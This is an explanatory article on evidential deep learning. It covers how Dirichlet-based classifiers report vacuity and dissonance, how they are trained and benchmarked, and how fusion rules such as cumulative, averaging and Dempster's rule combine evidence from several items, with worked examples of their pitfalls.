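# Evidential deep learning and its failures on tasks that combine several pieces of evidence

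## How an evidential network expresses uncertainty

Evidential deep learning is a method for building neural-network classifiers that output a probability for each class and a measure of how much support the network has for any class at all. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018) introduced it for image recognition in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*. They wanted a classifier that could tell an ambiguous photograph from one unlike anything in its training data, in a single pass through one network. *Prior and Posterior Networks*, a survey of the field by Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen (2021), lists applications in autonomous driving, remote sensing and medical screening.

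Many decisions rest on several inputs. A model may have to judge a claim from ten documents, combine images from a vehicle's cameras, classify a pathology slide from thousands of small patches, or infer a paper's subject from those of its neighbours in a citation network. Researchers have built evidential networks for such tasks because an input with little support could count for less. Some of these networks failed, for different reasons.

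In this field, "evidence" means the non-negative number that an evidential network outputs for a class, which users read as support for that class. The network computes evidence from items, such as documents, camera views or image patches. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications*, suggest that "observation" might be a better word, since the number behaves like a count of how often a class has come up. They add that evidence in this sense is unrelated to "model evidence" in Bayesian statistics.

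### What a softmax output leaves out

An ordinary classifier ends in a layer that produces one real number, a logit, for each of K classes. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so that the results are positive and add up to 1. The division discards the overall level of the logits. With three classes, logits of (1, 1, 1) and (10, 10, 10) both give each class a probability of one third, so the output does not show whether the network responded weakly or strongly to the input.

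Sensoy and colleagues objected that standard training fits a single list of probabilities without giving a variance for it, and that the exponential tends to inflate the probability of the leading class. To illustrate this, they trained LeNet, a small image-recognition network, on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and then rotated an image of the digit 1 step by step through 180 degrees. LeNet classified slightly rotated images correctly, but it classified the image as a 2 between 60 and 100 degrees and as a 5 between 110 and 130 degrees, with a high softmax probability for these wrong answers. In the evidential version of the same network, class probabilities fell sharply and uncertainty rose after about 50 degrees. This illustration uses only one digit, but *Ensemble-Based Dirichlet Modeling for Predictive Uncertainty and Selective Classification* (2026) repeats the warning that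 softmax scores, taken naively as confidence, can hide how reliable a model is.

Ulmer and colleagues describe a classifier trained on two classes whose data form overlapping clusters. If it gives a new point a probability of one half for each class, the point may lie in the overlap, where both classes occur equally often, or in a region with no training data, where the classifier has no basis for preferring either class. The probabilities are (0.5, 0.5) in both cases, so they can't be used to tell the two apart.

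Statisticians call the uncertainty in the overlap aleatoric, meaning that it comes from randomness in the outcome itself. As Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) explain in *probly*, a benchmark of methods for estimating uncertainty, even someone who knew the true probabilities could not predict the outcome with certainty. For example, recording more tosses of a fair coin does not make the next toss predictable. Uncertainty that comes from the model's lack of knowledge is called epistemic, and more data can in principle reduce it.

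In Bayesian statistics, epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which model is right, so measuring it requires a distribution over possible network weights. An evidential network has one fixed set of weights, so it lacks this distribution and uses a substitute.

### From network outputs to a Dirichlet distribution

That object is the Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over lists of class probabilities. With three classes, every possible list corresponds to a point in a triangle. The corners stand for certainty about one class and the centre for equal probabilities, and a Dirichlet distribution spreads its density over the triangle. It has one positive parameter αₖ per class, and its density at the list (p₁, …, p_K) is proportional to

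p₁^(α₁ − 1) × … × p_K^(α_K − 1).

If every parameter equals 1, all the exponents are zero and the density is flat, so every list of probabilities is as likely as any other. If the parameters are (50, 50, 50), the density is concentrated near the centre of the triangle. Both distributions have the same mean, one third for each class, but the flat one expresses ignorance and the concentrated one expresses near-certainty that the three classes are equally likely.

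The parameters also behave like counts. If we start from the flat Dirichlet distribution and observe each class k Nₖ times, Bayes' rule gives a new Dirichlet distribution with parameters 1 + Nₖ. An evidential network predicts these counts for a new input. Researchers call them pseudo-counts because they do not come from counting actual observations.

The conversion takes only a few steps. The network keeps its usual architecture up to the final layer, which produces K raw outputs. Sensoy and colleagues replaced the softmax with a function that cannot return a negative number. They used the rectifier, or ReLU, which leaves positive values alone and sets negative ones to zero. The results are the evidence values e₁, …, e_K. Later work, as Gao and colleagues report, mostly prefers smoother functions such as softplus or the exponential, because the rectifier can cut off the training signal for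 some inputs. The evidence then fixes the parameters and their sum S, the Dirichlet strength:

αₖ = eₖ + 1  and  S = α₁ + … + α_K = total evidence + K.

The network's prediction is the mean of the distribution,

p̂ₖ = αₖ / S,

and the predicted class is the one with the largest value. The same numbers give a belief mass for each class and a quantity u, the vacuity:

bₖ = eₖ / S  and  u = K / S.

The K belief masses and the vacuity add up to 1. Vacuity is the share of belief that remains unassigned for lack of evidence. It equals 1 when the network outputs no evidence and approaches 0 as total evidence grows.

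Belief masses come from a theory that Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s. It generalises probability by allowing one to place belief on a set of possibilities without dividing it among the members. Belief on the set of all classes amounts to "I do not know". Audun Jøsang's subjective logic builds on this theory. An opinion in subjective logic consists of the belief masses, the vacuity, and a base rate for each class, which is the probability one would give the class before seeing anything. Every opinion corresponds to exactly one Dirichlet distribution, so one can convert between the two. In a ten-class example from Sensoy and colleagues, a belief mass of 0.8 for the first class and none for the others leaves a vacuity of 0.2. This gives S = 10/0.2 = 50, evidence of 40 for that class, and parameters (41, 1, …, 1).

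The 1 in αₖ = eₖ + 1 is a convention. Gao and colleagues give the general formula αₖ = eₖ + aₖW, where aₖ is the base rate and W is a positive prior weight. Sensoy and colleagues set every base rate to 1/K and W to K, which adds exactly 1 for each class. With this choice, vacuity depends on the number of classes as well as on the evidence. A total evidence of 9 gives a vacuity of 3/12, or 0.25, with three classes and 100/109, or about 0.92, with a hundred. A threshold that suits one task may therefore be useless for another.

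### Lack of evidence and conflicting evidence

If a network with three classes outputs the evidence (8, 1, 0), its parameters are (9, 2, 1), which sum to S = 12. The prediction, (0.75, 0.17, 0.08), favours the first class fairly clearly. The opinion assigns belief masses of 0.67, 0.08 and 0 to the classes and leaves the remaining 0.25 as vacuity. Dividing the vacuity equally among the classes and adding it to their belief masses gives the prediction. For the first class, 0.67 plus a third of 0.25 is 0.75.

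Now let the evidence be (20, 20, 0). The parameters are (21, 21, 1), S is 43, and the prediction is (0.49, 0.49, 0.02). Vacuity has dropped to 3/43, or 0.07, as its definition requires when there is a lot of evidence, but the evidence supports the first two classes equally. Low vacuity is therefore not enough reason to trust the predicted class, which here is an arbitrary choice between those two.

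*Multidimensional Uncertainty-Aware Evidential Neural Networks* (2020) distinguishes vacuity, which comes from a lack of evidence, from dissonance, which comes from conflicting evidence. Dissonance is high when different classes have large belief masses of similar size. Its calculation uses the balance between each pair of classes that both have some belief, which is 1 minus the ratio of the difference between their masses to the sum of their masses. Each class contributes its own belief mass multiplied by its average balance with the other classes, weighted by their belief masses, and dissonance is the sum of these contributions. Dissonance is 0.93 for evidence of (20, 20, 0), 0.17 for (8, 1, 0), and zero when there is no evidence. It does not correspond exactly to either aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty, and Gao and colleagues describe it as containing elements of both.

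### What the training loss rewards

The training data contain labels but no correct evidence values, so the network has to learn its evidence from a loss function, the quantity that training tries to minimize.

The loss of Sensoy and colleagues has two parts. For the main part, let y be a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. Imagine drawing a list of probabilities from the network's Dirichlet distribution, measuring its squared distance from y, and averaging over all possible draws. The average has an exact formula:

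Σₖ (yₖ − p̂ₖ)² + Σₖ p̂ₖ(1 − p̂ₖ) / (S + 1).

The left-hand sum is the error of the mean prediction, which is smaller when the prediction is closer to the label. The right-hand sum is the variance of the Dirichlet distribution, which is smaller when the distribution is more concentrated and shrinks as evidence accumulates. Sensoy and colleagues prove that the variance term is always smaller than the error term for each class, which they interpret as giving priority to fitting the data. They also prove that the error falls when evidence for the correct class increases, and when some evidence is removed from the wrong class that has the most.

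"Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty" compares its squared-error loss with two alternatives: the average cross-entropy over the Dirichlet distribution, and the negative logarithm of the correct label's average probability under that distribution. In the paper's trials, both alternatives produced excessively high belief masses and trained less stably. The paper uses squared error for these empirical reasons and leaves the theory to later work.

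A network trained on the main loss can still produce misleading evidence. In the paper's example, a network may learn to treat a large circular stroke as evidence for the digit 0, but some images of the digit 6 contain the same stroke. If there are few such images, removing this evidence could raise the loss on the zeros more than it lowers the loss on the sixes, and training will leave it in place.

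The remaining part of the loss, the KL penalty, addresses this. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and is zero when the two are identical. To compute the penalty, one sets the parameter of the correct class to 1, keeps the others as they are, and measures the divergence of the resulting distribution from the flat Dirichlet distribution. Evidence for the correct class therefore does not affect the penalty, which grows with the evidence for wrong classes. When the network cannot classify an input correctly, the penalty pushes the total evidence towards zero.

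The formulas give the following values for a three-class case in which the first class is correct.

| Evidence | Vacuity | Main loss | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0 |
| (8, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| (20, 20, 0) | 0.07 | 0.51 | 3.58 |

The main loss alone is lower when a network splits forty units of evidence evenly between the right class and a wrong one than when it gives no evidence. Adding the penalty reverses this order, even at a tenth of its full weight, where the total loss for (20, 20, 0) is 0.87. At full weight, the penalty for the single unit of wrong evidence in the (8, 1, 0) case is about twice the rest of the loss.

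A penalty of this size could flatten the network's output before the network has learned anything, so Sensoy and colleagues phased the penalty in gradually, a technique known as annealing. They multiplied it by λ = min(1, t/10), where t is the number of the current epoch (one full pass through the training data). The weight starts near zero and reaches 1 at the tenth epoch, which gives the network time to learn to classify correctly the inputs it at first gets wrong.

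*Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists what users expect from such training: high evidence for the correct class, low evidence for the others, and high vacuity on unfamiliar inputs. The loss acts directly on the evidence for correct and wrong classes, but nothing in it concerns unfamiliar inputs, because every training example belongs to a known class. Users can only hope that high vacuity far from the training data will result from this training. Ulmer and colleagues similarly observe that the usual way of training Dirichlet networks does not reward the ideal behavior, and that most later variants try to change this. Davies, Cerutti and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge from Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning*, go further and argue that the KL penalty mixes the two kinds of uncertainty, because it removes evidence wherever training classes overlap.

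### The experiments of 2018 and a benchmark of 2026

Sensoy and colleagues tested the method on familiar and unfamiliar images, and on images altered to cause mistakes. They compared it with an ordinary softmax network, dropout (which runs one network repeatedly with random units switched off), a deep ensemble of separately trained networks, and three Bayesian networks. All the methods used versions of LeNet.

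On the MNIST digits, the evidential network classified 99.3% of test images correctly, and its six competitors classified between 99.1% and 99.5%. On a harder task, classifying small colour photographs of dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks (five of the ten categories in CIFAR-10), it reached 83%, against 76% for the softmax network, 79% for the deep ensemble and 84% for the best competitors. The network therefore provided its uncertainty output with little or no loss of accuracy. Discarding predictions above a vacuity threshold, and lowering that threshold step by step, raised accuracy on the remaining images to 100%.

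The unfamiliar images were letters from the notMNIST collection for the digit classifiers, and the five categories left out of training for the photograph classifiers: aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer. No answer could be correct, so a good classifier should spread its probabilities evenly. Entropy measures this spread. It is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log K, when all K classes are equally probable, which is 2.30 for the ten digits and 1.61 for the five photograph categories. The results were published as curves without summary figures. On both tasks, the entropy of the evidential network's predictions was closer to the maximum than that of any competitor's.

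Sensoy and colleagues made the altered images, known as adversarial examples, with the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel by a small fixed amount in whichever direction raises the network's loss. They left the deep ensemble out of this test because its training already included adversarial examples. As the shift grew on MNIST, the dropout network kept the highest accuracy but was highly confident in its wrong answers. The evidential network lost more accuracy, but its wrong answers had high entropy. On the photographs, too, the competing networks were the ones that stayed confident when wrong.

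These results made the method's reputation. Sensoy and colleagues compared entropies because the competing methods had no vacuity, which was fair to those methods. However, entropy depends only on the mean prediction, so a network with no evidence for any digit would have scored the same as one with a thousand units of evidence for each. The comparison on letters and unseen photographs therefore showed that evidential predictions become more uniform on unfamiliar images, but not whether vacuity, the method's distinctive output, made the difference.

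Eight years later, in November 2026, Hofman and colleagues compared 23 methods in a common framework, with less favourable results. They used much larger networks than LeNet and, for one set of tests, the thousand-class ImageNet collection. One test was selective prediction, in which a classifier may decline its most uncertain cases, scored by the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of cases declined. Another was telling familiar from unfamiliar images, scored by the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image receives a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5. Unfamiliar images are called "near" if they resemble the training categories and "far" if they do not.

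| | ImageNet, selective | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-10, selective | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single softmax network | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.993 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.997 | 0.901 | 0.928 |
| Evidential network | 0.907 | 0.735 | 0.743 | 0.987 | 0.861 | 0.890 |

The evidential network scored lower than the plain softmax network in every column. On CIFAR-10 some of the gaps are small, and the gap for far images is within the variation between training runs. On ImageNet the gaps are well outside that variation. The third test was active learning, in which a model chooses which examples people should label next. On a 26-class task of recognising letters from numerical features, the evidential network's accuracy averaged 0.177, while an ordinary network with randomly chosen examples averaged 0.934. Accuracy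 that low looks more like a failure to learn the task than a result of poor uncertainty estimates, and some non-evidential methods also collapsed on the same data.

### One forward pass, and the main variants

Much of the method's appeal is that it needs less computation than the alternatives. A deep ensemble requires training several networks, then running all of them for every prediction to measure how far they disagree. Dropout needs only one trained network but many passes through it. An evidential network gives its prediction and its vacuity in a single pass, using simple formulas. This saves a lot of computation when the input comes from a camera in a moving car or a slide with thousands of patches.

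Ulmer and colleagues also show a case where a Dirichlet network, which needs less computation, gave more sensible output than an ensemble or a dropout network. They trained a Dirichlet network, an ensemble of 50 networks and a dropout network on the Iris data, which record the petal measurements of three species of flower, and then tested them on a point far from all three groups. Most of the ensemble's and the dropout network's predictions still favoured two of the species, while the Dirichlet network gave an almost flat density. This was a toy problem with two measurements per flower, and the 2026 figures for ImageNet show the opposite result.

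Several variants change where the Dirichlet parameters come from. Prior networks, proposed by Malinin and Gales in 2018, train on both familiar and unfamiliar examples, with a flat Dirichlet distribution as the target for the unfamiliar ones. EDL-GEN, by Sensoy and others in 2020, creates unfamiliar examples by adding noise to a compressed representation of the training images. Posterior networks, by Charpentier and colleagues in 2020, estimate the density of each class's training data around an input and multiply it by the number of training examples in that class. Natural posterior networks use a single density estimate for all classes and also handle other kinds of prediction, including numerical ones. Deep evidential regression, by Amini and colleagues, predicts a number instead of a class and replaces the Dirichlet distribution with one over possible means and variances.

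Other methods keep the 2018 design and change parts of it. R-EDL treats the prior weight W as a tunable setting and drops the loss's variance term, which its designers consider partly responsible for overconfidence. I-EDL weights the loss toward classes with little evidence and penalizes excessive evidence. *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) simplifies the loss within a framework that also covers the ordinary softmax classifier.

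### Measuring calibration and performance across classes

Experiments on these networks often report two scores, one of which is expected calibration error (ECE). A classifier is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. To compute ECE, one sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, then averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. Suppose a classifier makes 60 predictions with a confidence of 0.9, of which 48 are correct, and 40 with a confidence of 0.6, of which 24 are correct. The gaps are 0.1 and 0, so the ECE is 0.06. For an evidential network, the confidence is normally the largest of the values αₖ/S.

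The measure, which *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) credits to Naeini and colleagues, became common after *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that calibration in recent networks was getting worse even as their error rates fell. The 2017 paper also found that the best remedy is often to divide all the logits by a single number, chosen on data held back from training. This softens or sharpens the probabilities without changing which class is most probable.

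ECE tests the predicted probabilities but not vacuity. In *Calibrated and uncertain?*, Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025) tested an evidential network on artificial two-class data with known true probabilities. The network was reasonably well calibrated wherever training data were plentiful, but its average uncertainty rose with the amount of training data.

The other score is macro F1. Precision for a class is the share of the classifier's predictions of that class that are correct, and recall is the share of the class's true members that the classifier correctly identifies. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two (twice their product divided by their sum), so it is low if either is low. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of F1 over all classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

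A classifier can have an ECE of zero and still have a low macro F1. Suppose that 70% of cases belong to one class, 20% to another and 10% to a third, and that a classifier always predicts the largest class with a confidence of 0.7. Its accuracy is 70%, which matches its confidence exactly, so its ECE is zero. Its F1 is 0.82 for the largest class and zero for the other two, so its macro F1 is 0.27.

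## Ways to combine several items, and what each assumes

The network described so far takes one input and returns one Dirichlet distribution, so a case with several items needs an extra step. Engineers can merge the items before classification, or classify each item and merge the resulting opinions with a formula called a fusion rule. Different rules can produce very different vacuities from the same opinions.

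For a given class, let e₁ and e₂ be the evidence from items 1 and 2, and let b₁ and b₂ be the corresponding belief masses. Let u₁ and u₂ be the items' vacuities.

### Averaging the inputs

The simplest procedure represents each item as a list of numbers of fixed length, called an embedding, averages the lists, and gives the average to a single network:

x̄ = (x₁ + … + xₙ) / n, then evidence = f(x̄).

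*I Know What I Don't Know* (2026), a paper on drawing conclusions from several documents, includes a baseline that averages text embeddings and classifies the average with an evidential network. This needs only one pass and no changes to the loss, but averaging discards the number of items and the distances between their embeddings. Ten copies of a document have the same average as one copy. Two documents with opposite content may average to a point that resembles neither, and no general formula links the network's evidence at that point to the evidence it would give for each document alone.

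### Adding or averaging the evidence

The alternative is to run the network on every item and combine the outputs. The most direct rule adds the evidence for each class:

e = e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ.

Cumulative fusion, as subjective logic calls it, sums the evidence for each class across items, then adds 1 to each total to get the Dirichlet parameters. If one observer has seen a class eight times and another has seen it five times on different occasions, the total is thirteen. With a flat prior, multiplying the items' Dirichlet densities gives the same result, because each density is proportional to a product of class probabilities raised to the power of their evidence, and multiplication adds the exponents. *The Cumulative Rule for Belief Fusion* derives the rule from Dirichlet distributions and notes that neither the order nor the grouping of the items affects the result.

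In terms of opinions, the rule for two items is

b = (b₁u₂ + b₂u₁) / (u₁ + u₂ − u₁u₂)  and  u = u₁u₂ / (u₁ + u₂ − u₁u₂).

*Subjective Logic Encodings* (2025) uses this version to merge several annotators' judgements of the same example. As the number of opinions grows, vacuity tends towards zero.

Averaging fusion divides the sum by the number of items:

e = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) / n.

Bezirganyan, Sellami and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Learning with Uncertainty Quantification based on Discounted Belief Fusion*, show that averaging gives a fused vacuity equal to the harmonic mean of the individual vacuities, n / (1/u₁ + … + 1/uₙ). They also point out that the result depends on the order of the items if a program averages the first two, then averages that result with the third, and so on. Each new item halves the weight of all the earlier ones, so four items get weights of 1/8, 1/8, 1/4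 and 1/2. Averaging all the items in one step avoids this.

Jøsang (2018), in *Categories of Belief Fusion*, matches each rule to a kind of situation. Cumulative fusion suits independent witnesses who testify whether they saw the accused at the scene, or separate fingerprint, voice and face sensors that check one person's identity. Each source contributes something new, so uncertainty should fall. Averaging suits a jury, because all the jurors have heard the same proceedings and adding more jurors adds no evidence. *Cumulative and Averaging Fission of Beliefs* (2007) similarly recommends averaging for observers who have assessed the same material and perhaps interpreted it differently.

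Under plain averaging, a juror with no view dilutes the verdict. Jøsang accepts this for surveys of opinion, where a lack of belief should lower confidence in the result. For a panel of doctors discussing a diagnosis he prefers weighted fusion, in which each opinion's weight is its confidence, 1 − u:

e = [(1 − u₁)e₁ + … + (1 − uₙ)eₙ] / [(1 − u₁) + … + (1 − uₙ)].

A doctor with no evidence has a vacuity of 1 and therefore a weight of zero.

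### Dempster's rule for Dirichlet opinions

*Trusted Multi-View Classification* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) brought a different rule into evidential deep learning, a reduced form of Dempster's rule from Dempster–Shafer theory. The paper uses it to classify objects from several "views", such as a photograph and a text description, or different sets of features computed from one image. The full rule allows belief in any subset of the classes, so an opinion can have up to 2ᴷ masses. The reduced form keeps only the K belief masses for single classes and the vacuity.

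To apply the reduced rule, one multiplies every mass in one opinion by every mass in the other. The product of two beliefs in the same class goes to that class. So does the product of a belief in that class and the other opinion's vacuity, because vacuity is compatible with any class. The product of the two vacuities remains vacuity. Products of beliefs in different classes are contradictory, and the rule discards them. If C is their sum, dividing the remaining masses by 1 − C makes the total equal to 1 again:

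b = (b₁b₂ + b₁u₂ + b₂u₁) / (1 − C)  and  u = u₁u₂ / (1 − C).

The effect is easier to see in units of evidence. Since b = e/S and u = K/S, evidence equals K × b/u. Dividing the fused belief mass by the fused vacuity cancels 1 − C, which leaves

e = K(b₁b₂ + b₁u₂ + b₂u₁) / (u₁u₂) = e₁ + e₂ + e₁e₂/K.

The reduced rule therefore adds the two items' evidence for each class, as cumulative fusion does, and adds a further e₁e₂/K to each class that both items support. No term is negative, so the fused total is at least as large as either item's total, and the fused vacuity cannot exceed either item's vacuity.

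Han, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove this bound on vacuity in *Trusted Multi-View Classification with Dynamic Evidential Fusion* and present it as an advantage, because adding a view reduces uncertainty. They also write that vacuity increases when two views conflict. Both statements can hold if the increase is relative to the case where the views agree. Items that support different classes get no bonus, so their fused vacuity is higher than if they had agreed, but still no higher than either item's own vacuity.

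The formula can also be written as a product:

1 + e/K = (1 + e₁/K) × (1 + e₂/K) × … × (1 + eₙ/K).

Under Dempster's rule, evidence grows exponentially with the number of items that agree. Suppose there are three classes and ten items, each with 3 units of evidence for the same class. Adding the evidence gives 30 units. Under Dempster's rule, each item doubles the product, which reaches 1,024, so the fused evidence is 3 × (1,024 − 1) = 3,069 units.

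The bonus also depends on the prior weight W, which is set by convention. If W equals the number of classes K, two items with 9 units each for the same class yield 45 units when there are three classes, but only 18.8 when there are a hundred. Jøsang sets W to 2 instead, which makes the bonus e₁e₂/2 and the total 58.5 for any number of classes. Cumulative fusion adds the two items and gives 18 in every case. *The Cumulative Rule for Belief Fusion* lists this independence from the prior constant as an advantage of the rule.

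When several Dirichlet distributions share a flat prior and summarize separate observations, fusing them gives the Dirichlet distribution whose evidence is the sum of theirs. Han and colleagues (2022) therefore go too far when they say that fusing several Dirichlet distributions has no closed-form solution, which is their reason for using opinions instead.

Dempster's rule is traditionally presented as a way to combine independent sources, but Jøsang argues that it is better suited to combining constraints, where every source is completely reliable and rules some options out. In his example, a group of friends is choosing a film, and each will accept only certain ones. They need a film that everybody accepts, and if there is none, they stay at home. In the formula, total conflict makes the denominator, 1 − C, zero, so the result is undefined. Jøsang considers this the right outcome for the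 friends but not for witnesses, because any witness may be mistaken.

Van der Heijden, Kopp and Kargl (2018), in *Multi-Source Fusion Operations in Subjective Logic*, applied all these rules to the same three opinions on a yes-or-no question. The first opinion had a belief mass of 0.10 for "yes", a belief mass of 0.30 for "no", and a vacuity of 0.60. The corresponding values were 0.40, 0.20 and 0.40 for the second opinion, and 0.70, 0.10 and 0.20 for the third.

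| Rule | Belief in "yes" | Belief in "no" | Vacuity | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.509 | 0.164 | 0.327 | 0.673 |
| Weighted | 0.562 | 0.146 | 0.292 | 0.708 |
| Cumulative | 0.651 | 0.209 | 0.140 | 0.721 |
| Dempster | 0.738 | 0.184 | 0.078 | 0.777 |

Every rule favours "yes", and the probabilities differ by at most about ten percentage points, but the vacuities differ by a factor of four. A user who accepts only answers with a vacuity below 0.1 would accept the answer from Dempster's rule and reject the other three.

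### Four demands on a fusion rule

It seems reasonable to make four demands of any procedure for combining items:

- An empty item, one with no evidence for any class, should change nothing.
- A duplicate of an item already present should add nothing.
- Agreement between independent items should strengthen belief.
- Conflict should show in the reported uncertainty.

Suppose there are three classes, item A has evidence (9, 0, 0), and item B has evidence (0, 9, 0). Each has a vacuity of 0.25 on its own. The table gives the vacuity after fusing A with an empty item, with an exact copy of itself, with an independent item that has the same evidence, and with B.

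| Procedure | Empty item changes nothing | Duplicate adds nothing | Agreement strengthens belief | Conflict shows in vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average the inputs | No guarantee | Yes (0.25) | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| Add the evidence | Yes (0.25) | No (0.14) | Yes (0.14) | No (0.14) |
| Average the evidence | No (0.40) | Yes (0.25) | No (0.25) | No (0.25) |
| Weighted average of the evidence | Yes (0.25) | Yes (0.25) | No (0.25) | No (0.25) |
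| Reduced Dempster rule | Yes (0.25) | No (0.06) | Yes (0.06) | Only relative to agreement (0.14) |

For the fusion rules, the columns for duplicates and for agreement contain the same numbers. A fusion rule receives only the evidence, and two independent items that agree can supply exactly the same evidence as one item and its copy. No formula can therefore satisfy both requirements without information about where the items came from. To choose a rule, Jøsang asks the analyst whether two equal opinions should leave the result unchanged. If they should not, he recommends cumulative fusion. If they should, he asks whether an empty opinion should affect the result, and recommends averaging if so and a weighted average if not.

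Even the averaging rules handle duplicates properly only when there are no other items. Averaging A and B gives (4.5, 4.5, 0), a tie. Adding a copy of A changes the average to (6, 3, 0), which favours the first class, although total evidence is still 9 and vacuity is therefore unchanged. In the same way, a news story repeated word for word on ten websites would outweigh a correction on a single site.

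None of the fusion rules raises vacuity above 0.25 when A is combined with B. Adding the evidence gives the same vacuity for A and B as for A and its copy, because vacuity depends only on the total evidence. The conflict is still visible in the prediction, which is (0.48, 0.48, 0.05) after addition, and in dissonance, the measure of conflicting evidence, which is 0.86. Bezirganyan and colleagues object to evidence averaging because it makes a decision based on two conflicting sources look as reliable as one based on two that agree. With Dempster's rule, too, the prediction may not reveal a conflict, as a later section shows for two contradictory views.

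### Independent items

Cumulative fusion and Dempster's rule both require items that are independent given the class. For two items x₁ and x₂ and a class y, this means

P(x₁, x₂ | y) = P(x₁ | y) × P(x₂ | y).

Conditional independence means that once the class is known, one item provides no further information about the other. The items may still be related through the class. Two photographs of the same cat will resemble each other because both show a cat, which doesn't violate the condition. The condition fails if they also share a blur from the same dirty lens.

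*I Know What I Don't Know* multiplies probabilities instead of adding evidence, but it relies on the same condition and warns that correlated items lead to double counting. In its worked example, five documents about a company's tax compliance, taken one at a time, give the answer "high" a probability of between 0.62 and 0.72. Multiplying these probabilities and rescaling gives more than 0.99. If the five documents had all restated a single audit, the probability should have stayed near 0.7.

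Han and colleagues define their rule for independent sets of masses, but much of their data does not meet that condition. In the 2022 paper, one dataset represents each handwritten digit by six sets of features, and another represents each photograph of a face by three. All the features describe a single image, so a smudge or a shadow can distort several of them at once. Fusion still helped accuracy, and on the faces their basic method reached 92.0%, compared with 84.4% for the evidential method of Sensoy and colleagues. Combining overlapping items can therefore improve the choice of class while exaggerating the support for it.

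Independence given the class does not fully justify adding evidence. Suppose two independent items both have the evidence (9, 0, 0), so that each gives the first class a probability of 0.83. If all three classes are equally common and each item's probabilities are correct, Bayes' rule gives the first class a probability of 0.98. Dempster's rule gives 0.96, and adding the evidence gives only 0.90. The results differ because a Dirichlet distribution describes unknown class frequencies. Adding evidence is exact when each unit stands for a separate observation drawn from the same frequencies, like balls from an urn. The argument from counts is only an analogy for a document about one company, because the document is not a set of such draws and the company has only one true class.

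### A common scale and equal reliability

Addition also requires the evidence from different items to be on a common scale, so that 10 units mean the same amount of support whichever item they come from. This may not hold when each view has its own network. Suppose one network gives 5 units to the first class and another gives 30 to the second, but the second network's outputs are consistently ten times too large. The sum favours the second class by 30 to 5, although on a common scale the first would lead by 5 to 3. Averaging has the same weakness, and Dempster's rule magnifies it by multiplying the values. Han and colleagues train their networks together, with one loss for each view and another for the fused opinion. This encourages comparable values to some extent but doesn't guarantee them.

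Even on a common scale, the rules treat all sources as equally reliable. Vacuity does not correct for this, because a network may produce a lot of evidence from a faulty camera. Subjective logic offers a separate correction, discounting, which reduces an opinion's belief masses before fusion. *Subjective Logic Encodings* applies it to annotators, using a second opinion about how reliable each annotator is. Bezirganyan and colleagues use a simpler version that goes back to Shafer, with a reliability η between 0 and 1:

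b′ = ηb  and  u′ = 1 − η + ηu.

At η = 1 the opinion is unchanged, and at η = 0 it becomes empty. If item A has a reliability of 0.5, its belief mass falls from 0.75 to 0.375 and its vacuity rises from 0.25 to 0.625. Its evidence falls by 80%, from 9 to 1.8. The value of η has to come from knowledge of the source or from another calculation.

### Counting the prior once

The remaining condition is that the 1 in α = e + 1 is added only once, however many items are combined. *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) interprets this 1 as a Bayesian prior, the flat Dirichlet distribution from which the network starts. All the items bear on the same case, so the case needs only one prior. Van der Heijden and colleagues keep the prior separate, and their fusion rules combine only the evidence.

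A program that stores the Dirichlet parameters can easily break this condition by adding α where it should add e, which counts the prior once for every item instead of once in total. Suppose there are three classes and five items with no evidence, each with parameters (1, 1, 1). Adding the parameters gives (5, 5, 5), so S is 15 and vacuity is 3/15, or 0.2, which wrongly indicates substantial support. Adding the evidence gives (0, 0, 0), and adding the prior once gives (1, 1, 1), so S is 3 and vacuity is 1, the correct value when there is no evidence.

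Summing α instead of evidence is an error that gives n empty items a vacuity of 1/n. Ten documents with no relevant content would give 0.1, and a pathology slide with a thousand uninformative patches would give 0.001. The correct parameter for each class is the sum of the n values of α minus (n − 1). Averaging α does not cause this error, because the mean of several values of e + 1 is the mean evidence plus 1.

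The error also distorts predictions when some items do have evidence. If item A is combined with four empty items, the correct parameters are (10, 1, 1), with a probability of 0.83 for the first class and a vacuity of 0.25. Adding α instead gives (14, 5, 5), with a probability of 0.58 and a vacuity of 0.125, so the prediction is less decisive even though the reported support has grown.

If the mistake occurs only when a trained network's outputs are combined, it does not change accuracy or macro F1, because the extra n − 1 is the same for every class and the class with the most evidence still has the highest probability. Calibration error may change, because the probabilities move towards equality, but that change does not identify the cause. A direct test is to fuse several items with no evidence and check that the vacuity is exactly 1.

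## Why an evidential network can stop learning

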